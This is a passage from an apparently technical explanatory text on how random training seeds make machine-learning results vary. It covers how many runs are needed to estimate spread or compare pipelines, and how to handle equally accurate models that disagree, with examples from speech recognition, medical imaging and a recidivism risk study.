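$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where $\chi^2_q$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $q$. The table gives the two factors that multiply $s$, and the interval for a measured spread of 2.0 points.

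| Runs | Lower factor | Upper factor | Interval if $s$ = 2.0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 | 1.0 to 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

Ten runs estimate the spread to within a factor of about two, which is usually enough to tell a spread of 0.1 points from one of 2 points. Three runs give little more than its order of magnitude. For example, the three Greek-language models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the interval for the true value is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

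Comparing two spreads takes more runs. In Satter and colleagues' DNA experiments, the scores of three fine-tuned copies of DNABERT-2 had a standard deviation of 0.52 points after ordinary pretraining and 0.29 after pretraining on the reduced data. This difference is not significant, because with three runs in each group, one standard deviation would have to be about six times the other. With ten runs in each group, it would have to be twice the other. If a change to the pipeline halves the spread, an engineer needs about 18 runs before the change and 18 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

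These figures are too optimistic if a few runs are much worse than the rest. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined 1,000 public copies of one small image network, each trained from a different seed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 48.7% with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, but the worst copy was 8 points below the median. They repeatedly drew ten runs and calculated an upper limit on the variance that should exceed the true value 80% of the time. It did so only 61% of the time, because a small sample usually contains none of the very bad runs.

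### Catching an occasional bad model

Suppose that a share $p$ of the models a pipeline can produce fail some requirement. The chance that $n$ independent runs include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For this chance to reach 95%, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$. That is 14 runs if a fifth of the models are bad, 29 for a tenth, 59 for a twentieth and 299 for a hundredth. An engineer who trains ten models, as in the study under "Testing dermatology classifiers by skin tone", would miss a failure that affects a tenth of the models about 35% of the time. In Knopov and Shvai's collection, there is a 60% chance that ten runs include none of the worst 5% of networks.

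By the same formula, if $n$ runs all pass, the engineer can be 95% confident that the share of bad models is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. This bound is still 26% after 10 passing runs and falls to 6% after 50.

Seeing a failure in a few runs is weak evidence of how common it is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated from one bad run among three that the failure occurs in roughly one run in three, but the 95% interval for that rate is 1% to 91%.

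The first training run can also be an unusually bad one, so testing only one run can give a badly misleading score. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) compares BERT-based models for images and text, each pretrained ten times. LXMERT's first pretraining run was the worst of its ten, scoring 10 points below their average on one retrieval task.

The same formula applies to finding an unusually good model. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) suggests that engineers try at least 30 seeds when selecting a run. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of including one from the best tenth, but the engineer still needs a test to identify it.

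### Comparing two pipelines

Suppose an engineer trains each of two pipelines $n$ times and compares the average scores. If both have a run-to-run spread of $\sigma$, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. As in the calculation for skin-type photographs, a true difference $\delta$ has an 80% chance of showing up as significant at the 5% level if it is 2.8 standard errors wide. Solving for $n$ gives

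$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the clinic's pipelines have a spread of 2 points, the clinic needs 7 runs of each to detect a difference of 3 points and 63 to detect a difference of 1 point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the same calculation to a spread of 5 points. It takes 16 runs per pipeline to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points, and 99 for 2 points.

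The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. An engineer who estimates it from the same runs should add about one run to each pipeline.

With only one run of each pipeline, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ even if the pipelines are equally good. The difference has to exceed $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$, before chance is an unlikely explanation. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos, that would be 12 points. Their largest measured effect was 6.3 points. They calculated that confirming it with 90% power would take about 11 runs per pipeline, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not do that many runs in either case. The only accuracy difference they kept was a 6.9-point gap between training recipes, which was based on 15 separately trained models.

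The spread between runs depends on the measure as much as on the pipeline. Across the same three Greek runs, the models always reasoned in Greek and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41%. Knopov and Shvai found a similar contrast for 25 copies of BERT fine-tuned on three language tasks, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 6.1 points. An engineer who used the spread from the steadiest task would have planned far too few runs for the least steady one.

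Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed if each run of one pipeline has a natural partner in the other. The engineer can then analyse the differences within pairs, which takes about $7.85\,s_d^2/\delta^2$ pairs, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating $s_d$ from a pilot of about ten seeds and setting $\delta$ to the smallest improvement worth having.

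Pairing can work well when the models in each pair share a starting point. Sellam and colleagues took 25 copies of BERT, pretrained from different seeds, and continued training each on text in which they had randomly swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she". They measured how closely each copy's pronoun choices followed the gender balance of occupations. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlap, but the correlation fell in most copies, and the average fell by 0.16 (p = 0.001).

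Using the same seed number in two different pipelines doesn't by itself link their runs. Knopov and Shvai compared two training methods using shared seed numbers and found that outputs were about as alike between runs with the same seed (correlation 0.878) as between runs with different seeds (0.876).

The engineer should fix the number of runs in advance. Testing for significance after each of five batches of runs raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for agents in a simulated grid world, avoids this with a plan file written before training. The file lists three pilot seeds and a rule for drawing 27 more, and both designs use the same 30 seeds.

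### Published improvements smaller than the spread

Researchers often report gains that a different seed could have produced. Le and Cao's networks for handwritten digits had nearly equal accuracy but very different shares of provably stable answers. They compared that spread with the gains in 11 papers on provable robustness. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

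Le and Cao's highest spread for the Mars images was 11.8 points, and at that spread, confirming even the largest gain would take 23 runs of each method. At their highest spread for digits, 28.9 points, it would take 136. But they measured the spread on the Mars images for several sizes of pixel change, and most of the results were near 6 points, which would require only about 6 runs of each method. Le and Cao also trained small networks in the ordinary way, whereas methods in this field typically train networks specifically to be provable, and those may vary less. Le and Cao's results are a strong reason to measure the spread of such methods, but they don't show that the 11 gains are false.

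Medical imaging has a similar problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* calculates the probability that a paper's winning model is really no better than its rival. To the uncertainty from the test patients, it adds the seed variance of each model, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$:

$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

The researchers set both spreads to 1 point, about the middle of the published range of 0.2 to 2.4 points. A larger test set shrinks the first term but not the other two. Even with unlimited patients, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and a measured lead of 1 point would have a 24% chance of having the wrong sign. The lead would have to exceed 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%.

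The researchers conclude that, with realistic test sets, a lead must exceed 3 points to be convincing. For classification with fewer than 300 test images, even a 6-point lead can leave more than a 5% chance of error. Most published comparisons don't meet these thresholds.

The calculation may be too strict for large studies. The published spreads come from small test sets, in one case 16 patients, so they already include some of the noise in the first term. The researchers expect less variation on larger test sets, though not necessarily within subgroups.

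### Showing that two pipelines perform alike

Knopov and Shvai use an equivalence test because a non-significant difference isn't evidence that two pipelines perform equally well. The engineer chooses a margin $m$ in advance, below which a difference would not matter, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the pipelines' average scores. The pipelines count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $m$.

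The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the measured difference. If the pipelines are truly equal, the measured difference falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The margin must therefore cover $1.645+1.28$ standard errors, so

$$n \approx \frac{17.1\,\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

A test comparing two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each, prompted Knopov and Shvai's work. The average AUCs for detecting unfamiliar images differed by 0.0056, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. Knopov and Shvai calculated that two runs of each method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods were identical. Twelve runs of each would raise that chance to 80%, after a correction for small samples. If the true difference were the measured 0.0056, an 80% chance would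 require about 42 runs of each.

The figure of 12 depends on a spread estimated from two runs per method, and that estimate is so uncertain that the right number could be anywhere from 4 to thousands. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by as many new runs as the formula gives. They tested this procedure on the collection of 1,000 networks by drawing both groups from the same pool, so the true difference was zero. With a pilot of five runs per group, the procedure established equivalence only 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%, because small pilots underestimate the variance more often than they overestimate it.

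They then replaced the pilot variance with its upper 80% confidence limit. For two groups of five, this multiplies the variance by about 1.74. The success rate rose to between 78% and 80%. At the wider of the two margins they tried, the average total number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50.

### Pretraining runs and fine-tuning runs

An engineer who trains $P$ pretrained models and fine-tunes each of them $F$ times gets $PF$ final models, but their scores are not independent. If $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between pretraining runs and $\sigma_F^2$ the variance between fine-tuning runs, the variance of the average score is

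$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{PF}$$

More fine-tuning runs shrink only the second term, so the variance can't fall below $\sigma_P^2/P$. The next table applies the formula to 100 final models, using the shares of variance calculated for BERT under "Testing language models with contrastive examples". Pretraining accounted for 55% of the variance on spelling errors and 16% on HANS. Each cell gives the standard error of the average as a multiple of the standard deviation of a single model.

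| Pretraining runs × fine-tuning runs | Spelling errors | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 5 × 20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 25 × 4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On spelling errors, fine-tuning one pretrained model 100 times gives a less precise average than two complete runs from scratch. The standard error of the two-run average would be 0.71 times the standard deviation across complete runs. If $\sigma_P$ is estimated from five pretraining runs, its 95% confidence interval extends from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate.

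Pretraining takes far more compute, so the best design is a compromise. If a pretraining run costs $c_P$ and a fine-tuning run $c_F$, the most precise average for a fixed budget comes from

$$F = \sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_F}\cdot\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_P^2}}$$

If one pretraining run takes as much compute as 100 fine-tunings, the best number of fine-tunings per pretrained model is about 9 for spelling errors and 23 for HANS. The rest of the compute should go to more pretraining runs.

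Some models also give random outputs, which adds another layer. *Memory or a Clock?* separates the effects of the training seed, the test map, the combination of the two, and the randomness of each attempt. With $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ attempts at each map, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{map}}^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}^2}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

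Repeating each attempt reduces only the last term.

### The speech-recognition study

Studies of whether speech recognition works equally well for different groups of people usually train each system once. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained one system to see how much the gaps between groups would change. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B on 460 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. In this released model, one network encodes the audio, a second compresses it, and a language model writes the transcript.

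The study compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, the degree of compression. It used six seeds at the standard setting, one of those seeds at four other settings, and four more runs to complete a grid of three settings by three seeds, for a total of 14 models. Every run began from the same released weights, so the seed could affect only dropout and the order of the examples.

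Word error rate is the number of word errors divided by the number of words spoken. Across the six seeds, it varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection recorded by volunteers. The model with the best result on LibriSpeech had the worst on Common Voice. Across three seeds of a larger version of the system, with 8 billion parameters, the rate varied by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

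To measure ethnic disparities, Ginjala and colleagues used another collection, Fair-Speech, and divided the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates by the overall error rate. In the three-by-three grid, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this normalized gap and compression for 8.3% (p = 0.009). But compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

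The ethnicity figure probably overstates the general importance of the seed. The researchers chose this measure before seeing any results, but planned to keep it only if the seed's effect was at least 1.5 times that of compression. In a broader and more representative count, the spread between seeds was larger than the spread between compression settings in 23 of 30 combinations of speaker group and fairness measure.

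For Black speakers, the worst-served group, error rates across the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. That is 2.7 times the width of the 95% interval for one run, which was 1.76 points when bootstrapped over the recordings. This ratio understates the difference, because the range of six values typically covers about 2.5 standard deviations and a 95% interval covers about 3.9. The standard deviation between seeds was therefore roughly four times the sampling error.

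The next table gives their estimates of how many runs a comparison needs. The first row uses the normalized gap, and the others use the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's.

| Measure | Spread between seeds | Runs per system to detect a difference of 0.5 | To detect a difference of 1.0 | Smallest convincing difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
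| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 | 3.38 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |

The first row has entries of 1 only because 0.5 is nearly five times the spread. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in the normalized gap would take 19 runs of each system. All the entries depend on a spread estimated from six runs, and the 95% interval for that spread extends from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. The required number of runs grows with the square of the spread, so the 5 in the second row could be anything from 2 to 30. Ginjala and colleagues call the entries accurate only to an order of magnitude.

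They also checked whether a larger test set would remove the variation. The accent test originally had 2,333 recordings, with only 51 from one group. They enlarged it to 8,998, with 1,500 from each group, and the bootstrap interval became nine times narrower. The standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. Most of this variation came from overall accuracy, because models with more errors everywhere also had a higher accent ratio (correlation 0.94). The ethnicity gap depended much less on overall accuracy (correlation 0.31).

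Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings weakened the effect. The spread caused by the seed then exceeded the spread caused by compression in only 6 of the 30 combinations, and the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 0.5 in the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one. But increasing clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours raised the spread by 37%, and training for three passes instead of one raised it by a further 20% on the ethnicity gap. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) also warns that the variance between runs can jump at particular amounts of training data. An engineer who changes the training data should therefore measure the spread again.

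### When retraining costs too much

Engineers can sometimes use other people's training runs instead of doing new ones. Sellam and colleagues released their 25 copies of BERT for this purpose. Each copy took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's machine-learning chips. An engineer who builds on BERT can fine-tune several of these copies to see how much the pretraining seed matters, without repeating the pretraining.

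Testers can save compute by finishing one partly trained model several times instead of training several models from scratch. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this with a language model of 1.6 billion parameters, repeating the last 10% of its training three times on different data. Across the three resulting models, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points for the average score over ten tests, but about 0.9 for one of those tests, a set of common-sense questions. Both figures are probably lower than they would be for complete retraining, because the three models shared their starting weights and the first 90% of their training.

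Engineers who test many settings can pool small groups of runs. With two runs at each of ten settings, each pair gives one independent comparison, and together they estimate a common spread about as precisely as 11 runs of one setting, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 1.75 times the estimate. This works only if the settings have similar spreads. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measures the standard deviation across ten pretraining runs at each of 21 points in training, then averages the results. The points come from the same runs, so they add less information than 21 separate experiments would.

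Using small models to estimate how much large ones vary between training runs is risky. The relative spread of image generators barely changed with model size, but in Jordan's experiments with BERT, the larger model's spread was about ten times the smaller one's.

Training in stages also helps. The clinic could begin with three runs and stress-test the resulting models. If one model breaks a requirement by more than sampling noise could explain, the pipeline can produce bad models, and the clinic can use its remaining budget to fix it. If all three pass, the clinic may still have missed a problem, because three runs have a 73% chance of missing a failure that affects a tenth of the models. Only more runs can lower that chance. A clinic that can train only one model should limit its claims to that model and repeat every stress test after each retraining.

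## What to do when the models disagree

After the stress tests, a clinic may have ten models that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs but not on dark ones, and that give some patients different answers. It can keep the best model, average the models' predictions, send disputed cases to a human grader, change the pipeline so that it produces fewer bad models, or withhold the system from use. The right response depends on how often the models disagree and which patients they disagree about.

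### Measuring disagreement

Let $h_0$ be the model the clinic has chosen, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of $K$ equally accurate models that contains it, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the cases. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set differs from the chosen one:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\ \text{for some}\ h\in\mathcal{R}\,\big]$$

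Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the clinic switched to one other model:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in\mathcal{R}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Marx and colleagues introduced both measures. Apicella and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of cases on which at least two models differ. This gives the same number as comparing each model with the chosen one, because if two models differ, at least one of them must also differ from the chosen model.

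Self-consistency describes a single case. It is the probability that two models picked at random from the set agree about that case:

$$SC(x) = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[h_i(x)=h_j(x)]$$

Suppose four models judge ten photographs, and the clinic has chosen model A. R means "refer", H means "send home", and bold type marks a mistake.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
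|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | R | R | R | R | R | H | H | H | H | H |
| Model A | R | R | R | R | R | H | H | H | **R** | **R** |
| Model B | R | R | R | R | R | H | H | **R** | **R** | H |
| Model C | R | R | R | R | R | H | **R** | H | H | **R** |
| Model D | R | R | **H** | **H** | R | H | H | H | H | H |

Each model is right on eight of the ten photographs. At least one of the others differs from A on photographs 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so the ambiguity is 60%. Switching from A to B or C would change two decisions, and switching to D would change four. The discrepancy is therefore 40%, the most that two models with 20% error each can differ.

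The four models form six pairs. All six pairs agree on photographs 1, 2, 5 and 6. Three pairs agree on photographs 3, 4, 7 and 8, where one model disagrees with the other three, and two pairs agree on photographs 9 and 10. The average self-consistency is $(4 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.33)/10$, or 67%.

Ambiguity can only rise as the clinic trains more models, because each new model may disagree on a case where the earlier ones all agreed. Average self-consistency doesn't tend to rise or fall with the number of models, so it is better for comparing sets of different sizes. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate scoring rules to predict whether people released from prison in Catalonia would reoffend. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test set, so the ambiguity was about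 30%. But two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of people, so replacing one rule with another would typically change only 9% of the predictions.

Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest average self-consistency possible for a given average error rate. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong on a yes-or-no case, $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree about it, and the total number of disagreements is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across the cases. In the example, the eight mistakes would fall on eight different photographs, and self-consistency would be 60%. For a large set of models with average error rate $e$, the minimum is close to $1-2e(1-e)$. The scoring rules that Singh and Castillo started from were wrong about 35% of people, which gives a minimum of about 54%. The 91% they measured means the rules mostly make the same mistakes.

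Agreement can be much lower. Among networks that Apicella and colleagues trained, ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but usually stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On several of their datasets, a small group of examples accounted for most of the disagreement. A clinic can compute these measures on ungraded photographs from a new camera because none of them requires correct answers.

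### Keeping the best run

Suppose the clinic keeps the run that scores highest on the stress test. Its ten models have true accuracies on dark photographs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the small stress set adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+3^2}=3.6$ points. The best of ten values from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 5.5 points better than average. The share of its lead that is real is

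$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2} = \frac{2^2}{2^2+3^2} = 31\%$$

where $\sigma$ is the true spread and $\tau$ is the noise. The winner is really only about 1.7 points better, and a clinic that quoted its score would overstate its accuracy by nearly 4 points.

A stress set of about 80 photographs would produce 3 points of noise if, for any two runs, one is right and the other wrong on 15% of the photographs. With 750 photographs, the noise would fall to 1 point, and the model with the best stress score would truly be 2.8 points better than average. Training 20 models and keeping the 80 photographs would raise that true advantage to only 2.1 points.

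The clinic should report the chosen model's score on a second stress set that it didn't use to make the choice. With 160 dark photographs, it could choose on half and report the score on the other half. The chosen model would then be about 1.7 points better than average, instead of about 2.1 if the clinic chose on all 160, but the selection wouldn't inflate its reported score.

The expected correlation between the models' scores on two stress sets of this size is also 31%. An engineer can therefore estimate how much of a model's lead will last by splitting a stress set in two and correlating the models' scores on the halves. Le and Cao cite Jordan's finding that seeds ranking high on one set of ordinary test images did no better than other seeds on a second set, with a correlation of 3.1%. In their own experiment on provable stability, the correlation was high for handwritten digits and often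 weak for Mars images, so keeping the best run would have worked much better for the digits.

Le and Cao still advise against choosing a seed this way. They object that this turns the seed into a setting tuned after validation, and that a large gain from a new seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task. They acknowledge the counterargument that a proof of stability concerns one particular network, so how the engineer found it shouldn't matter. A fresh test set solves the tuning problem, but it answers their second objection only for the conditions it covers. Scores on different stress tests are often weakly related, so the best run on dark photographs may be no better than average on blurred ones.

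### The blood-smear study

Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, trained a network to detect the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The images were photographs of blood from infected mice, taken with a smartphone through a microscope. They repeated the training with five seeds and scored every run on the same 420 test images.

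| Run | AUC | Share of parasite images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 88.2% |
| 2 | 0.946 | 88.5% |
| 3 | 0.929 | 80.3% |
| 4 | 0.918 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 0.916 | 80.7% |
| Average | 0.934 | 83.5% |

The headline AUC of 0.961 comes from the run that did best on the test set. Lee and colleagues say so, and give the five-run average of 0.934 as their estimate of expected performance. But their detailed results, including the comparison with an earlier system that scored 0.942, use the best run. The average is below the earlier system's score, although the two aren't strictly comparable because that system judged individual objects rather than whole images. The 95% interval for the best run, 0.940 to 0.978, reflects only the choice of test images, and three of the five runs fall below it.

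The best run may really be better than the others. Its interval implies sampling noise of about 0.01, and the measured spread between runs is 0.019, so by the formula above, roughly three quarters of its lead would carry over to similar images. A laboratory that installed this exact network could therefore expect an AUC of about 0.95 on such images, while one that retrained it from the published recipe should expect 0.934. The 0.95 estimate is rough because it depends on five runs and on test images from only about five slides. Lee and colleagues could have avoided the problem by using their 312 validation images to pick the run and then reporting its test score.

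### Averaging the runs

An engineer can also combine all the runs by averaging their predicted probabilities or taking a majority vote. Voting reduces errors when the models make mistakes independently. If five models are each right on 80% of dark photographs and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on 94%.

But models from one pipeline often make the same mistakes. Suppose two of the five ignore brightness and score 90%, while the other three rely on it and fail on the same 30% of photographs. The majority vote fails on those photographs and scores 70%. D'Amour and colleagues warn in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that some of the equally accurate models generalize badly, so averaging all of them may not beat a carefully chosen one on a stress test. They add that engineers can combine the two approaches by averaging only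 the models that meet the requirements.

Averaging also makes decisions more repeatable, but it helps least for the patients on whom the runs disagree most. If 80% of a pipeline's runs would refer a patient, two single runs disagree about that patient 32% of the time, while two separate majority votes of five runs each disagree only 11% of the time. If the runs split evenly, two votes disagree half the time, just as two single runs do.

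The clinic also has to run every model for every patient, and its decisions become harder to explain. Singh and Castillo consider this loss of interpretability a serious drawback when the stakes are high. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of disagreement alongside any averaged explanation, because the average may hide that the models relied on different features.

### Passing disputed cases to a person

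The system can also abstain when the runs disagree and leave the decision to a grader. Apicella and colleagues recommend treating such cases as uncertain, but they didn't test how this affects decisions.

The rule for when the system abstains greatly affects how many photographs the grader has to read. In the ten-photograph example, if the system abstains whenever any model dissents, the grader reads six photographs and the models get the other four right. If it abstains only on the two photographs that split the models evenly and follows the majority elsewhere, the grader reads two and the majority is right on the other eight. A rule that requires unanimity becomes stricter with every run the clinic adds, so the rule should specify the share of runs that must agree, such as 80%.

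Abstaining when the runs disagree can't catch mistakes that all the runs share, such as the variants that all five copies of Basenji2 got wrong. Workload is another limit, since a unanimity rule would have sent roughly 560 of the 1,881 people in the Catalan test set to a human assessor.

Singh and Castillo found that models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the decision threshold. If that is also true in the clinic, a single model could catch many disputed cases by flagging photographs with predicted probabilities near the threshold. This shortcut is riskier on a new camera, where a model's probabilities may be badly calibrated. The clinic should also check whether one group of patients accounts for most of the disputed cases, since those patients would wait longer for an answer.

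### Adding constraints or data

When an underspecified pipeline produces models that behave differently depending on the random seed, the engineer can also add a constraint that every model must satisfy, or data that penalize the unwanted behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if underspecification is the main problem, a constraint shouldn't reduce in-distribution accuracy, because some of the equally accurate models already satisfy it.

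The kidney injury model's predictions changed when D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times in the stress test. They also trained a version without any timestamps, and its in-distribution accuracy was identical. They call the result preliminary, but it suggests that the network didn't need the time of day to predict as well as it did. The runs might still disagree, because a network could infer the time from the blood tests that accompany a creatinine measurement. An engineer would have to repeat the stress test to find out. D'Amour and colleagues also cite work that reduced BERT's reliance on gender stereotypes with little or no loss of accuracy.

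Constraints may also make models agree more. Singh and Castillo allowed no negative weights, so that progress in rehabilitation can't raise a person's risk score. They suggest that this requirement, together with their limits on group disparities, may partly explain why their 78 rules agreed so often.

If a constraint clearly lowers in-distribution accuracy, the forbidden cue was probably useful on the training data, and the failure is at least partly structural. Removing the ink marks from the skin cancer images would probably have this effect. The clinic would then have to decide how much accuracy on familiar data to give up for safer behaviour elsewhere.

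New data can help even when nobody knows which cue the models are using, but adding it doesn't always make the runs more alike. For example, when Koh and colleagues added a slide from the new hospital, average accuracy there rose, but the spread between runs also widened. Copying a strong run's internal representation into a weaker run, as in the experiment with city maps, is still a research method.

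### Not deploying

The clinic should keep the system out of use, or limit it to the cameras on which it passed, if no run meets the requirement, if the stress set is too small to distinguish good runs from bad ones, or if there are more disputed cases than the graders can read.

The clinic should compare the system with whatever it would use instead. In Catalonia, keeping the existing risk tool and replacing it would both harm people, in different ways. The tool, in use since 2009, failed to flag 84% of the people in the test set who went on to reoffend. Singh and Castillo's basic scoring rules missed 17%, but they wrongly flagged 43% of the people who didn't reoffend, compared with 5% for the existing tool.

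### Arbitrary treatment or a chance to choose

If equally accurate models disagree about a person, the outcome depends partly on which model an engineer happened to keep. Heilmann and colleagues argue that a choice based only on similar performance is arbitrary, and that people should be able to find out when models disagree about them so that they can contest the result. They also describe the opposing view that a large set of equally accurate models is an opportunity, because it may contain a simpler or fairer model with little loss of accuracy. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that a model picked at random can be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one available.

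Their study tests both views on records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons. The test set contains everyone released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended within five years. The models were simple scoring rules with whole-number weights. Among rules within 1 percentage point of the best error rate on the training data, they searched for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten searches produced the 78 rules.

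The search found fairer rules and reduced the largest difference in error rates between groups to about 5 percentage points on the test set. A prison service could give this as a reason for choosing one of them over a rule picked at random. But the 78 rules, though about equally accurate and fair, still disagreed about 30% of the people. The prison service could justify its choice to a group this way, but it couldn't use the same reason to explain to a person why one rule labelled them a likely reoffender when another wouldn't have.

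For these people, Singh and Castillo propose a lowest-risk policy, which gives each person the lowest score that any of the 78 rules assigns them. The next table compares it with the alternatives on the test set. CatBoost is a more complex, tree-based method that an outside audit had recommended.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Largest group gap in wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
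| Existing tool | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| Basic scoring rules | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

Compared with the basic scoring rules, the policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people among the 1,881 and miss about 77 more reoffenders. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who reoffend and people who don't, hardly changes (70.0% and 70.6%). Overall accuracy rises mostly because most people don't reoffend. The policy still had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods compared for settling disagreements, which included averaging and picking a rule at random for each person.

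Part of this advantage comes from the training data. People released between 2015 and 2018 who hadn't reoffended were missing, because five years had not yet passed since their release when the 2019 releases began. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data were reoffenders, almost twice the share in the test set, so rules trained on them are likely to overestimate risk. A policy that lowers scores corrects some of this overestimate. Singh and Castillo point out that any training set assembled at the time of deployment would have the same gap. A higher threshold on a single rule would also reduce wrong flags, so the fairest comparison is with a single rule that flags the same number of people. The policy also depends on how many rules are in the set, because adding rules can lower a person's score but never raise it.

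Singh and Castillo also base their case for the policy on who is harmed by a mistake. Prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule, so they can't show that an equally good one would have favoured them. The policy automatically gives them what a successful appeal would. Each score also comes from one readable rule, whereas an average does not. However, the policy misses more people who reoffend, and it judges different people by different rules. If the prison service later retrains the models, a prisoner's score may also change for reasons unrelated to their progress.

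An eye clinic might lean the other way, because its worst mistake is to send home a patient with a disease. In the ten-photograph example, if the clinic refers every patient flagged by at least one model, it catches all five who need referral but also refers four who don't. If it refers only patients flagged by all four models, it makes no unnecessary referrals but misses two patients who need one.

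Institutions therefore have to measure how serious the arbitrariness is in each case. The Catalan result comes from one prison system and one type of model, and a rule the search didn't find might still give a different result for a person on whom all 78 rules agreed. An institution can defend its choice better if it sets the criterion before seeing the results, measures how many people the choice affects, and publishes a policy for deciding their cases that considers whom a mistake would harm.

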